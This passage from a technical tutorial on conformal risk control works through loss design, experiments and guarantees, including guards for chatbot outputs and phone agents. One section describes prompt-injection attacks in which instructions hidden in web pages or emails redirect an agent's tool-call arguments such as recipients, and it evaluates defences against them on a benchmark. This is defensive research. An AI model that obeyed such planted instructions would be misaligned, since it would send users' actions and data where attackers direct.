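**Distance in a label hierarchy.** ImageNet is a large collection of photographs whose classes form a tree, with specific classes such as "table lamp" below general ones such as "lamp". The system starts from the most probable class and can move up the tree to a more general label. It outputs the most specific label on this path whose classes have a total score above λ, or the top of the tree if there is none. The loss is

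L(λ) = (steps from the output label up to the nearest label that includes the true class) / D,

where D is the depth of the tree. Bai and Ramdas's loss for CIFAR-100 is a version of this with two levels.

In a small example tree of depth 2, "animal" includes "dog" and "cat", and "dog" includes "beagle" and "poodle". The model assigns 0.5 to beagle, 0.3 to poodle and 0.2 to tabby, a kind of cat, and the animal is a tabby. When λ is below 0.5, the system outputs "beagle". This is two steps below "animal", the nearest category above it that includes the tabby, so the loss is 1. From 0.5 the system outputs "dog", with a loss of 0.5, and from 0.8 it outputs "animal", with a loss of 0. Each move up the tree either shortens the distance to a category that includes the true class or leaves it at zero. ImageNet's hierarchy has a depth of 14, so the experiment's target of 0.05 allowed an average distance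 of 0.7 steps. With a ResNet-152 classifier, the output was nearly always a single specific class.

**Words in an answer.** The fourth task was question answering. The system scores several hundred candidate answers and outputs all those with a score of at least −λ. To compare a candidate with a reference answer, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines two shares: precision P, the share of the candidate's words that appear in the reference, and recall R, the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate. The score is F1 = 2PR/(P+R), and the loss is

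L(λ) = 1 − (the highest F1 of any candidate in the set against any reference answer).

The paper calls F1 a geometric average, but its example fits the harmonic average given here. The candidate "jesus" has a precision of 1 and a recall of ½ against the reference "Jesus Christ". The harmonic average of these is 0.67, close to the paper's 0.66, whereas the geometric average is 0.71.

In the experiment, raising λ adds whole candidates to the set and leaves the existing ones unchanged. The loss depends on the highest F1 score in the set, which a new candidate cannot lower, so the loss cannot rise. This would not hold if λ controlled the length of a single answer, because F1 falls when an answer contains extra words. Lengthening "Jesus" to "Jesus Christ" lowers the loss from 0.33 to 0, but lengthening it again to "Jesus Christ in the gospel of Luke" raises the loss to 0.5, because only two of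 the six words that count (the measure ignores articles) are in the reference.

The published formulas for the hierarchy and for question answering have the opposite sign on λ, so the output shrinks as λ grows. The versions here reverse the sign so that a larger λ always means more caution.

### Results over random splits

For each task, Angelopoulos and colleagues randomly split the data into calibration and test cases 1,000 times and computed the average loss on the test cases each time. The table also shows the theoretical lower bound, α − 2/(n+1).

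| Task | Calibration cases | Test cases | Target | Lower bound | Mean risk | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp pixels | 1,000 | 781 | 0.1 | 0.0980 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
| MS COCO labels | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0995 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |
| ImageNet hierarchy | 30,000 | 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 |
| Natural Questions (F1) | 2,500 | 1,110 | 0.3 | 0.2992 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 |

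Every mean lies between the lower bound and the target, to the four decimals given. The procedure therefore leaves little of the permitted risk unused on loss curves from real models. The experiments provide less evidence about the assumption on the data, because shuffling one fixed pool makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable by construction.

The guarantee applies to the mean, not to each split. If the polyp results are roughly normally distributed, the average loss on the test images was above 10% in about 45% of the splits. The loss varies between splits partly because of the choice of calibration images and partly because there are only 781 test images.

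Meeting the target is also weak evidence that the output is useful. In the question-answering experiment, the average output contained between 20 and 30 candidate answers. The loss depends only on the best of them, so it does not count the others that a reader would have to sort through. Angelopoulos and colleagues judged these sets reasonable in size, and chose the target of 0.3 after inspecting answers by hand.

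The same experiment did not strictly have a safe endpoint. Its largest output was the full list of candidates from the top 100 retrieved passages. If none of those passages contains anything like the right answer, the loss is above 0.3 even with the full list. Adding a final setting that outputs every possible string of words would satisfy the theorem, and the rule would rarely select it.

### Common losses that fail the check

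**Precision and the false discovery rate.** The false discovery rate is the expected share of a system's positive predictions that are false, so the loss on one case is one minus precision. For a tumour mask, this is the share of marked pixels that are healthy. Raising the lowest score the system accepts makes it more cautious, because it marks fewer pixels. Suppose an image has four pixels: a healthy one scoring 0.9, two tumour pixels scoring 0.8 and 0.7, and another healthy one scoring 0.6.

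| Lowest score accepted | Pixels marked | Healthy pixels marked | Share of marked pixels that are healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The loss first falls, then rises as the stricter cutoff removes true tumour pixels and leaves the healthy pixel with the highest score. Treating the marking of more pixels as the cautious direction doesn't help, because the loss also rises somewhere when the column is read from bottom to top. This happens because the denominator of precision, the number of marked pixels, changes with the threshold. The number of healthy pixels marked never rises from top to bottom, so dividing it by the number of pixels in the image, which is the same at every cutoff, would give a monotone loss.

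Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learn then Test* that the false discovery rate may be nearly monotone in practice. If the model ranks pixels well, images like the one above are rare. These exceptions may do little damage, but the theorem assumes there are none.

**Overlap with the true region.** Intersection-over-union divides the number of pixels in both the mask and the tumour by the number in at least one of them. One minus this ratio is a popular loss because it counts both missed tumour and wrongly marked tissue. For a four-pixel tumour, a mask containing just two of those pixels has a loss of 0.5. Expanding the mask to cover exactly the tumour lowers the loss to 0, and adding four healthy pixels raises it back to 0.5.

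**Accuracy among answered questions.** A user may let a classifier withhold answers and want at most a share α of the answers it gives to be wrong. Raising the threshold can raise the error rate among those answers. Suppose the classifier answers ten questions and gets one wrong, an error rate of 10%. If a higher threshold makes it withhold five of the nine correct answers, one of the remaining five is wrong and the error rate is 20%.

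This error rate is a conditional probability, so it first has to be rewritten as an expected loss. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, starts from the requirement

P(wrong and answered) ≤ α · P(answered),

and moves everything to one side, then adds α to both sides. The result is a limit of α on the expected value of a loss that is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and α for a withheld one. Raising the threshold past the system's confidence on a question changes the loss from 1 to α if the answer was wrong, but from 0 to α if it was right. Withholding a right answer therefore raises the loss.

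Dropping the penalty for withholding an answer gives the monotone loss described earlier, but the guarantee then covers wrong answers as a fraction of all questions, including those the system did not answer. A system that answers one question in a hundred, and always wrongly, has a risk of only 1%.

A loss that counts both missed harms and needless refusals can rise as λ rises. Suppose a filter refuses every request whose estimated harm is at least 1−λ. Its designer assigns a loss of 1 to a harmful request that gets through and 0.2 to a harmless one that the filter refuses. A harmless request with an estimated harm of 0.3 has a loss of 0 until λ reaches 0.7, and 0.2 from then on. The loss on that request would still rise if the designer replaced 0.2 with any smaller positive number.

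Aldirawi and colleagues used a loss of the same kind for detecting objects in photographs. The loss is 0.65 times the share of objects missed plus 0.35 times a penalty for reporting too many detections. The penalty is 0 for up to three detections and then grows by 0.2 with each further one, until it reaches 1 at eight. If a photograph contains two objects and the system reports three detections but finds only one object, the loss is 0.325. A fourth detection that finds the other object lowers the loss to 0.07, but four more detections, all useless, raise it to 0.35.

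In both examples the designer can often leave the penalty for caution out of the loss. The rule already picks the least cautious threshold it can, so limiting only the missed harms keeps needless refusals as low as the rule permits, but it doesn't guarantee how many there will be. A designer who needs to limit the total loss from both must either use a method that does not require monotonicity or replace the loss at each threshold with its largest value at that threshold or any higher one.

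### Several losses and one threshold

A hospital might want to limit the share of tumour pixels missed to 10% and the chance of missing a tumour entirely to 2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues handle this by running conformal risk control separately for each loss and using the most cautious of the resulting thresholds. If the two runs give thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75, the hospital uses 0.75.

The proof takes one line. Write λ̂ₖ for the threshold that the rule picks for loss k with target αₖ, and λ̂ for the largest of them. Because loss k is monotone,

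E[Lₖ(λ̂)] ≤ E[Lₖ(λ̂ₖ)] ≤ αₖ.

The guarantee needs no correction for the number of losses, even for an infinite family. However, every risk except the one that requires the highest threshold may end up well below its target. The losses must also all fall as the threshold moves in the same direction. If a limit on missed tumour requires λ to be at least 0.6 and a limit on healthy tissue marked as tumour requires it to be at most 0.5, no single threshold meets both.

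A related problem arises when someone may have tampered with the input, for instance by changing each pixel's brightness too little for a viewer to notice. For every calibration case, the user computes the largest loss that any permitted change could cause at each λ and applies the usual rule to these worst-case losses. They are monotone whenever the original loss is monotone for each altered input, because if raising the threshold doesn't increase any of the losses, it doesn't increase the largest one.

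This is stricter than limiting the average loss for each kind of change separately. Suppose two images are equally common. Brightening causes a loss of 0.2 on one and 0 on the other, while darkening does the reverse. The average loss is 0.1 for each change, so both meet a target of 0.1. But an adversary who chooses the change after seeing the image causes a loss of 0.2 every time.

In practice, the worst change can be hard to find. A user can try every alteration on a fixed list of ten, but a search over small changes to thousands of pixels may miss the most damaging one, and the computed loss is then too low. An upper bound on the worst-case loss is a safe substitute if it is monotone and meets the theorem's other conditions, but a loose bound leads to a more cautious threshold than the true worst case requires.

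## Harm and error losses for language models

A language model has no obvious threshold to tune, because its output is text. Developers create one by scoring the output and switching to a fallback, such as a refusal, when the score is worse than a threshold λ. If the fallback has a loss of 0 and λ affects only whether the fallback is used, the loss is monotone and conformal risk control applies. The table lists four common designs.

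| System | What λ sets | One case | Loss | Safe endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The suspicion score at which the filter withholds an answer | A prompt and its answer | The answer's harm score if released, otherwise 0 | Withhold every answer |
| Question answering | The confidence the system needs to answer | A question | 1 for a wrong answer, otherwise 0 | Answer nothing |
| Claim removal | The confidence a claim needs to stay in the answer | A whole answer | 1 if any false claim remains, otherwise 0 | Remove every claim |
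| Agent guard | The risk score at which the guard stops an action | A proposed action | 1 if a harmful action goes ahead, otherwise 0 | Stop every action |

The meaning of the target level depends on what counts as one case. If an agent proposes 50 actions per task and the target is 1% per action, the guarantee allows an average of half a harmful action per task. A developer who wants a limit per task has to treat the whole task as one case, with a loss of 1 if any harmful action goes ahead.

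The loss also has to describe the answer the user receives. Removing claims can leave an answer that reads badly, so some systems have a language model rewrite what remains. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that the rewrite can introduce new false claims. Computing the calibration losses on the rewritten answers doesn't fully solve this, because a higher λ changes the model's input and may make the rewrite worse.

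### A filter on harmful answers

Suppose a company draws 999 answers at random from its chatbot's traffic, and reviewers give each one a harm score h between 0 and 1. A classifier separately gives each answer a suspicion score s between 0 and 1. The filter withholds an answer if s is at least 1−λ, so the loss is

L(λ) = h if s < 1−λ, and 0 otherwise.

With a loss bound of 1 and a target of 1%, the harm scores of the released answers may sum to at most 1,000 × 0.01 − 1 = 9.

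| Threshold λ | Answers released | Sum of their harm scores | (Sum + 1) / 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 985 | 21.4 | 0.0224 |
| 0.3 | 962 | 12.6 | 0.0136 |
| 0.5 | 921 | 8.2 | 0.0092 |
| 0.7 | 806 | 3.5 | 0.0045 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0010 |

If these are the only thresholds available, the rule picks 0.5 and the filter withholds 78 of the 999 answers. The example assumes that withholding an answer does no harm, which would be wrong for a user who asks for the antidote to a poison.

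*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. A model called the Guardian estimates the risk of each proposed action. The system carries out the action if the estimated risk is at or below a cutoff τ. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to ask the user, reconsider or stop. The conformal risk control rule sets τ, so the guarantee is on expected loss.

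Feng and colleagues' formula limits the share of proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out. This is a weaker guarantee than their interpretation, in which a target of 1% means that, on average, at most 1% of the actions carried out are harmful. If the system carries out only half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of those it carries out can be harmful under the same target.

The formula also needs scores without ties. It sets τ to the upper limit of the cutoffs that satisfy the rule, and the system then carries out actions that score exactly τ. Suppose every action scores 0.5, half of them are harmful, and the target is 1%. Only cutoffs below 0.5 satisfy the rule, but their upper limit is 0.5, so the system carries out every action. The filter above avoids this by withholding answers that score exactly its cutoff.

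Feng and colleagues tested CORA on 150 harmful and 150 harmless phone tasks. On the harmful tasks, its harm rate was 4.37%, slightly above the 3.58% of AutoGLM, a phone agent with no guard, but it reached the right outcome on 79.8% of them, compared with 44.4% for AutoGLM. The test tasks came from a different source than the calibration data, so the theorem does not apply to these results.

A safety filter's guarantee can limit a loss other than harm. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scores answers with Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text, and replaces an answer with a refusal if a score exceeds its threshold. The paper proves a limit on expected loss, but in its experiment the loss is the unhelpfulness of the refusals. A filter that released every answer would meet this limit, however harmful the answers were.

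### Rare, high-risk arguments in tool calls

An average over all outputs can also hide harm concentrated in a small part of them. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied this in agents that act through tool calls, which are structured commands such as "send email" with arguments for the recipient, the body and so on. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email that the agent reads. Text from these sources may legitimately influence the body of a message, but it should not determine the recipient or a bank account.

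Rahman and colleagues give each argument a role, such as content, target (where the action is directed) or credential. The loss is 1 if untrusted text changed the argument against the user's intent and the guard let it through. If a role makes up a share p of all arguments and the overall risk is at most α, the risk within that role can be as high as α/p. Targets made up about 12% of the arguments in their data, so an overall limit of 1% allows a risk of about 8% for targets. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks, a guard with a 10% limit on overall risk kept that risk to 2.9% but let through every attacked target argument.

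To fix this, they run conformal risk control separately for each role, which limits the expected loss in each one. They also give a procedure with a high-probability guarantee, meaning that every group of arguments meets its limit for all but a small share of calibration sets. This procedure assumes that the arguments in a group are independent.

They tested the defences by replaying recorded runs of six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives averages over the models. They used a simplified imitation of PACT, an earlier defence that tracks the source of each argument.

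| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, rejecting flagged calls | Tasks completed, restoring trusted values | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Fixed threshold, modelled on PACT | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| CRC on the overall average | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| CRC for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

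Separate calibration stopped every attack but interfered with almost a third of the harmless arguments. The completion rates are estimates, because the agents could not try something else after a blocked call.

Some roles are too rare for a limit of their own. A 1% limit requires at least 99 calibration cases, but each calibration set had at most 22 credentials. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The pooled group as a whole can meet a 1% limit, but the risk for credentials alone could be much higher.

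The limits also depend on how common attacks are. In the benchmarks, attackers had tampered with 85% to 94% of the target arguments. If attackers tampered with only 1% of these arguments in real use, a guard that stopped nothing would satisfy a 1% limit. Calibrating on attacked arguments alone avoids this problem, because it limits the share of attacks that get through.

### The cost of abstaining

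Users often want to know the reliability of the answers they receive. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested whether letting a model abstain could keep the error rate among the answers it gives below a target. The study covered six open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and eight datasets. The tasks were finding names in text, extracting data into a fixed format, answering trivia-style questions and answering multiple-choice questions. Combining the models and datasets with six confidence scores and four targets between 5% and 20% gave 716 usable configurations.

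Despite the title, Kotte does not use the conformal risk control rule. For each threshold, the procedure computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the answers given, and it certifies the threshold if the bound is at or below the target. The guarantee is high-probability control with δ = 0.1. Kotte compared three ways of deciding whether a threshold passes:

- Hoeffding's inequality uses only the number of answers and the fact that each loss lies between 0 and 1. It certified 51 configurations.
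- The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance of the losses, and it certified 72.
- A betting test starts with one unit of money and bets that the losses will average less than the target. It passes a threshold if the money grows tenfold, and it certified 80.

All 51 configurations were among the 72, and all 72 were among the 80. None of them exceeded its target on the test data. In the 51 that all three methods certified, the system withheld an average of 7.6% of answers with Hoeffding's inequality and 6.2% with the betting test.

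Most failures had high base risk, which is the average loss when the system answers everything. Base risk averaged 3% for data extraction but 80% for Natural Questions Open, a set of factual questions, where no configuration qualified. Kotte derives the minimum amount of abstention from the base risk μ and the largest possible loss M. If the system answers a share p of the questions, the given answers contribute at most αp to the base risk, and the withheld ones at most M(1−p). Therefore

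μ ≤ αp + M(1−p), which gives 1−p ≥ (μ−α)/(M−α).

For Natural Questions Open, μ is 0.804, M is 1 and the minimum share of answers withheld at a 10% target is 78.2%. The models would answer 196 of 1,000 questions correctly. With a perfect confidence score, the system could give those 196 answers and about 22 wrong ones, and withhold the other 782. No calibration method can withhold fewer and still meet the target unless the answers improve.

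Conformal risk control would allow more wrong answers if withheld answers had a loss of 0. Errors would then be counted as a share of all 1,000 questions, so the system could give 100 wrong answers along with the 196 right ones.

Kotte's formula does not rule out a certificate for Natural Questions Open, since a system may withhold 78% of its answers. The necessary abstention is higher, however, because the confidence scores were far from perfect. The search procedure may also have contributed to the low counts, because it starts from the strictest threshold that gives at least 20 answers and stops at the first failure. With 20 answers, all three tests fail at every target up to 20%, even if every answer is right. At a 10% target, Hoeffding's inequality requires at least 150 answers with no errors. A configuration can therefore fail at the first step even if a less strict threshold would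 have passed.

Accepting more errors allows more configurations to be certified, but even with a target of 40%, the best of the three methods certified only 28% of them for finding names, 19% for multiple choice and 13% for question answering. Better models also help, with average base risk falling from 49% for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 36% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

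### False claims in descriptions of images

A system can remove the least certain claims from an answer instead of withholding the whole answer. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) did this in *IntroConformal* for models that describe images. They split each description into short claims and asked the same model whether each claim was true of the image. Each claim's score was the probability the model assigned to "Yes" relative to "No", and the system removed claims that scored below a threshold.

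The loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false, or 0 if none remain. Like other losses based on precision, it is not monotone. Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge this and use a high-probability bound, although they call the method conformal risk control.

The guaranteed limit is 17%, above the headline target of 10%. With 400 calibration images and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 5.4 percentage points for one threshold. The procedure chooses among up to 20,000 thresholds, and covering all of them at once requires a margin of 12.4 points. Atabuzzaman and colleagues calibrate with the smaller margin and add the 7-point difference to the target.

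Across nine combinations of model and task, the average loss on the test images was between 0.3% and 7.5%. The share of descriptions that the filter left with no claims ranged from 0% to 78%. For LLaVA-1.5 on everyday photographs, the filter removed 97% of the false claims, but more than half of the claims it removed were true.

Empty descriptions lower the average loss, so the average can understate how bad the remaining descriptions are. The effect is clearest for LLaVA-1.5 on 100 test images of invoices. The table compares the "Yes" score with the probability the model assigns to the claim's words.

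| Score | Average loss | Empty descriptions | Average share of false claims in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 7.5% | 40% | 12.5% |
| Probability of the claim's words | 7.0% | 92% | 87.5% |

The last column is the average loss divided by the share of descriptions that were not empty. The second score is slightly better on the guaranteed quantity, but it left only eight non-empty descriptions, and nearly everything in them was false.

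### When an automatic judge scores the loss

Human labels are expensive, so many developers ask another language model to judge whether each calibration output is harmful or false. The guarantee then limits the loss according to the judge. Suppose the judge labels each output harmful or harmless, and the filter's threshold comes from those labels. Splitting the harmful outputs by label gives

P(released and harmful) ≤ α + P(released, harmful and labelled harmless).

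The last term is the harm that the judge misses, and calibration does not limit it. If the judge detects a share r of the harmful outputs the filter releases, the true risk can be as high as α/r. A 1% limit therefore allows a true risk of up to 1.5% when r is two thirds, and up to 4% when r is a quarter.

Error rates of this size occur in practice. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) reports that its automatic labels missed about a third of unsupported claims. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which judges rejected fewer than a quarter of the outputs they should have.

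Even a judge that performs well overall can do badly on the harmful outputs that the filter releases. Suppose the judge flags 90 of 100 harmful outputs. The filter withholds 80 of those 90 and releases the other ten, along with the ten that the judge missed. The judge then flags only ten of the 20 released harmful outputs, so r is one half. This is likely when the filter and the judge are similar models, because they will often miss the same harmful outputs. A test on fresh data won't reveal the problem if the same judge labels the test data.

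Random errors mostly have the opposite effect. If the judge wrongly marks 5% of harmless outputs as harmful and the target is 1%, even a perfect filter can release only about a fifth of all outputs, because 5% of a fifth is 1%. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 15% of the calibration labels at random, the average loss, measured against the original labels, fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, while the share of empty descriptions rose from 25% to 77%.

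*SCOPE* (2026) reports a similar result for a system in which a language model picks the better of two answers or abstains. With a 10% target and 20% of the calibration labels flipped, many configurations abstained on nearly everything. Even a perfect judge would disagree with about 20% of those labels. These experiments show that random errors make the system less useful, but they do not show what happens when a judge consistently overlooks one kind of harm.

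If people label the calibration set, the judge's errors don't affect the guarantee. The judge can still supply the suspicion score, where its mistakes make the filter less useful but don't invalidate the limit. People have to label a random sample that includes outputs the judge rated harmless, because checking only flagged outputs would never reveal the harm it missed. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to decide when a language-model judge is confident enough to give a verdict. It guarantees, with high probability, a limit on the error rate among the verdicts given.

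A smaller human-labelled sample can measure the judge's errors instead. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's true and false positive rates, then uses them to correct a test on a large set of judged outputs. If the judge flags a share q of all outputs, including a share r of the harmful ones and a share f of the others, the true share of harmful outputs is (q−f)/(r−f). With q = 3%, r = 60% and f = 1%, it is 3.4%. This correction works directly for a fixed system, but choosing a threshold is harder because r and f can change with the outputs that the filter releases.

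*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that treating a human label as the truth measures a judge's agreement with the annotator, who may be wrong. Atabuzzaman and colleagues had one person check 372 claims, and that person agreed with the automatic labels on 86%. This figure doesn't show whether the other 14% were mostly false claims that the judge accepted, which would make the threshold too permissive, or true claims that it rejected.

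Even a correct label covers only the harm included in its definition. In CORA, labels depend on the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action, and the labelling rules exclude anything that happens later. An action that looks harmless at the time therefore has a loss of 0, even if it makes a damaging payment possible three steps later.

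## What the guarantee averages over, and when its data assumption fails

Suppose a hospital uses conformal risk control to calibrate its tumour program to a 10% limit on expected loss. The limit applies to the loss averaged over the random draw of both the calibration scans and the next scan. It doesn't guarantee that the expected loss will stay within 10% for the hospital's particular calibration set, or that the loss will for a particular patient's scan. Several other guarantees look similar but mean something different.

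### Guarantees that are easy to confuse

R(λ) is the risk at a fixed threshold λ. The chosen threshold λ̂ depends on the calibration set, so its risk R(λ̂) does too. If the calibration scans happen to be easy, λ̂ will be too low and R(λ̂) too high.

| Guarantee | Formula | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss (conformal risk control) | E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α | A company that calibrates hundreds of systems and cares about the total loss |
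| High-probability control | P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1−δ | A hospital that calibrates once and uses the threshold for years |
| Quantile of the loss | P(L(λ̂) ≤ ℓ) ≥ β | A doctor who can live with small misses but not with many large ones |
| Control within groups | E[L(λ̂) given group g] ≤ α for every g | A regulator who checks that a system works for both children and adults |
| Control for one input | E[L(λ̂) given input x] ≤ α for every x | A patient who asks about their own scan |

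A limit on expected loss and high-probability control at the same α do not imply each other. High-probability control allows the risk to exceed α on up to a share δ of calibration sets, where it could be as high as B. With α = δ = 0.1 and B = 1, the average risk could in principle reach 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

A limit on the average risk also limits how often R(λ̂) can be large, but only weakly. If losses are never negative and the average risk is at most αδ, the risk can exceed α for at most a share δ of calibration sets, since otherwise the average would be above αδ. Conformal risk control with a target of 1% therefore also guarantees a risk of at most 10% for at least nine in ten calibration sets. This requires a target ten times stricter than the 10% limit, but it needs only exchangeable data, while the usual methods for high-probability control assume independent draws from one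 distribution.

### How much the risk varies between calibration sets

For miscoverage, the spread of R(λ̂) has an exact formula if the cases are independent draws and no scores are tied. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 901st smallest calibration score. For a given calibration set, the coverage is the probability that a new score is at or below this cutoff. Replacing each calibration score with the probability that a new score is at or below it gives 1,000 independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 901st smallest of them.

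That number follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution, which is bell-shaped with a mean of 90.01% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives the proof for any n. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook that ties can only shift the distribution towards higher coverage.

The next table gives the chance that a single calibration set leads to a miscoverage rate above 10%, 11% or 12% when the target is 10%.

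| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of the risk | Above 10% | Above 11% | Above 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.96 points | 45% | 33% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 points | 48% | 14% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.30 points | 50% | 0.06% | practically 0% |

Nearly half of all calibration sets give a risk above the target. More data makes the excess smaller but does not change that proportion, because the rule is designed to put the average risk across calibration sets at the target. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) states that the usual guarantee "controls only the mean" of the distribution of coverage across calibration sets, while the lower tail describes how often an unfavourable set occurs.

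If a hospital draws one of the unlucky 2% of calibration sets and then processes 100,000 scans, its miscoverage rate will stay above 12%, because every scan gets the same threshold. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) recommends 1,000 calibration cases for α = 0.1, because about 96% of calibration sets of that size give coverage between 88% and 92%. Whether 1,000 cases are enough depends on how harmful a 12% error rate would be.

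Other losses have no such universal formula, but their risk varies between calibration sets for the same reason.

### Risk-controlling prediction sets

The hospital can ask for high-probability control instead. For each threshold λ, the method of Bates and colleagues uses the calibration losses at λ to compute an upper confidence bound R⁺(λ), which is at least as large as the true risk R(λ) with probability at least 1−δ. It then picks the smallest λ such that R⁺ is below α at λ and at every higher threshold.

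The rule needs no correction for the number of thresholds, even though there may be thousands and the bound may be wrong at some of them. Let λ* be the threshold at which the true risk is exactly α. (The proof assumes that the risk varies continuously, so that λ* exists.) The risk never rises with λ, so a chosen threshold with risk above α must lie below λ*. The rule selects such a threshold only if R⁺(λ*) is below α, the true risk at λ*. The method therefore fails only if the bound is wrong at λ*, which happens with probability at most δ.

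The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For losses between 0 and 1, it adds a margin of

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

to the average calibration loss. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the margin is 3.4 percentage points, so the calibration average has to be below 6.6% for a 10% limit. For losses that are either 0 or 1, Bates and colleagues recommend an exact calculation from the binomial distribution, which wastes much less. For other bounded losses they recommend a betting bound, related to the test that did best in Kotte's study.

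The table compares the rules for miscoverage with 1,000 calibration cases, a 10% limit and δ = 0.1.

| Rule | Misses allowed in calibration | Average risk | Calibration sets with a risk above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration average at most 10% | 100 | 10.09% | 53% |
| Conformal risk control | 99 | 9.99% | 48% |
| Confidence bound, exact binomial | 87 | 8.79% | 9% |
| Confidence bound, Hoeffding | 66 | 6.69% | 0.01% |

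The exact binomial bound permits 87 misses, compared with 99 under conformal risk control, and makes an excessive risk about one-fifth as likely. This seems worthwhile for a system that someone calibrates only once. The Hoeffding bound is far more conservative than the user requested.

Angelopoulos and colleagues present conformal risk control as more efficient than high-probability methods because its risk, averaged over calibration sets, approaches α at a rate of 1/n rather than 1/√n. For a single calibration set, the risk under conformal risk control still differs from α by an amount of order 1/√n, and high-probability methods must allow for this variation.

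Another experiment on the polyp images tested whether a high-probability method could replace conformal risk control, using 25 to 300 calibration cases. Setting δ to 0.5 makes that method target the median of R(λ̂), which does not strictly bound the mean. Even so, conformal risk control came 50% closer to the target and ran 14 times faster. Integrating Hoeffding's bound over all possible error sizes does give a valid bound on the mean, but at n = 1,000 it lowers the permitted calibration average by 2 percentage points, compared with 0.09 points for conformal risk control.

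### Learn then Test

The argument about λ* works only if the risk falls as λ rises. *Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, drops this condition by treating every threshold as a separate hypothesis test.

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each candidate λ, take as the null hypothesis that the setting is unsafe, meaning R(λ) > α.
3. Compute a p-value for each null hypothesis. If the setting is unsafe, its p-value is at or below u with probability at most u, for every u between 0 and 1. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the setting is safe.
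4. Correct for the number of tests, so that the chance of passing even one unsafe setting is at most δ.
5. Choose any setting that passed.

The p-value for λ uses only the losses at λ, so the loss need not be monotone in λ. The correction in step 4 covers all the tests at once, so the user can choose among the passing settings by any criterion, even one computed from the same calibration data.

Suppose the filter whose loss counts both missed harms and needless refusals has n = 1,000 calibration requests, α = δ = 0.1, and a list of five thresholds. When the average loss is below α, Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value of exp(−2n(α − average loss)²).

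| Threshold λ | Average loss | p-value | Bonferroni | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.086 | fails | passes |
| 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.0007 | passes | passes |
| 0.7 | 0.050 | 0.0067 | passes | passes |
| 0.6 | 0.060 | 0.041 | fails | passes |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.449 | fails | fails |

The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of tests, so a threshold passes if its p-value is at most 0.02. The least cautious threshold that passes is 0.7. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin grows slowly with the number of thresholds, from 3.4 points for one to 4.4 for five and 6.8 for a thousand.

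Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the thresholds. The user fixes the order in advance, here from 0.9 downwards, tests each threshold at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. In this example, the procedure selects a threshold of 0.6. The procedure can pass an unsafe threshold only if it passes the first unsafe one in the order, and the chance of that is at most δ. The same argument justifies the confidence-bound rule at λ*.

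As in Kotte's search, a failure at the first threshold ends the procedure, even if later thresholds would have passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore offer a version that starts from several points in the order and divides δ among them. If no threshold passes, Learn then Test returns nothing, whereas conformal risk control can always return its safe endpoint.

Separate tests also allow settings that consist of more than one number. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks medical summaries, uses both methods. It limits hallucinated statements with a single threshold, set by conformal risk control. To limit omissions, it uses fixed-sequence testing to choose a setting from a two-dimensional grid, because no single direction on the grid is "more cautious".

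### A limit on the quantile of the loss

All these methods limit an average over new cases. A doctor may care less about the average than about how many scans go badly wrong, and want the program to miss more than 20% of a tumour on at most 5% of scans. In symbols, with ℓ = 0.2 and β = 0.95, the requirement is

P(L(λ̂) > ℓ) ≤ 1−β.

Angelopoulos and colleagues obtain this from conformal risk control by replacing the loss with a new one that is 1 if L(λ) > ℓ and 0 otherwise. The expected value of the new loss is the probability on the left. The new loss is monotone whenever the old one is, and its bound is 1. The rule then picks the smallest λ for which

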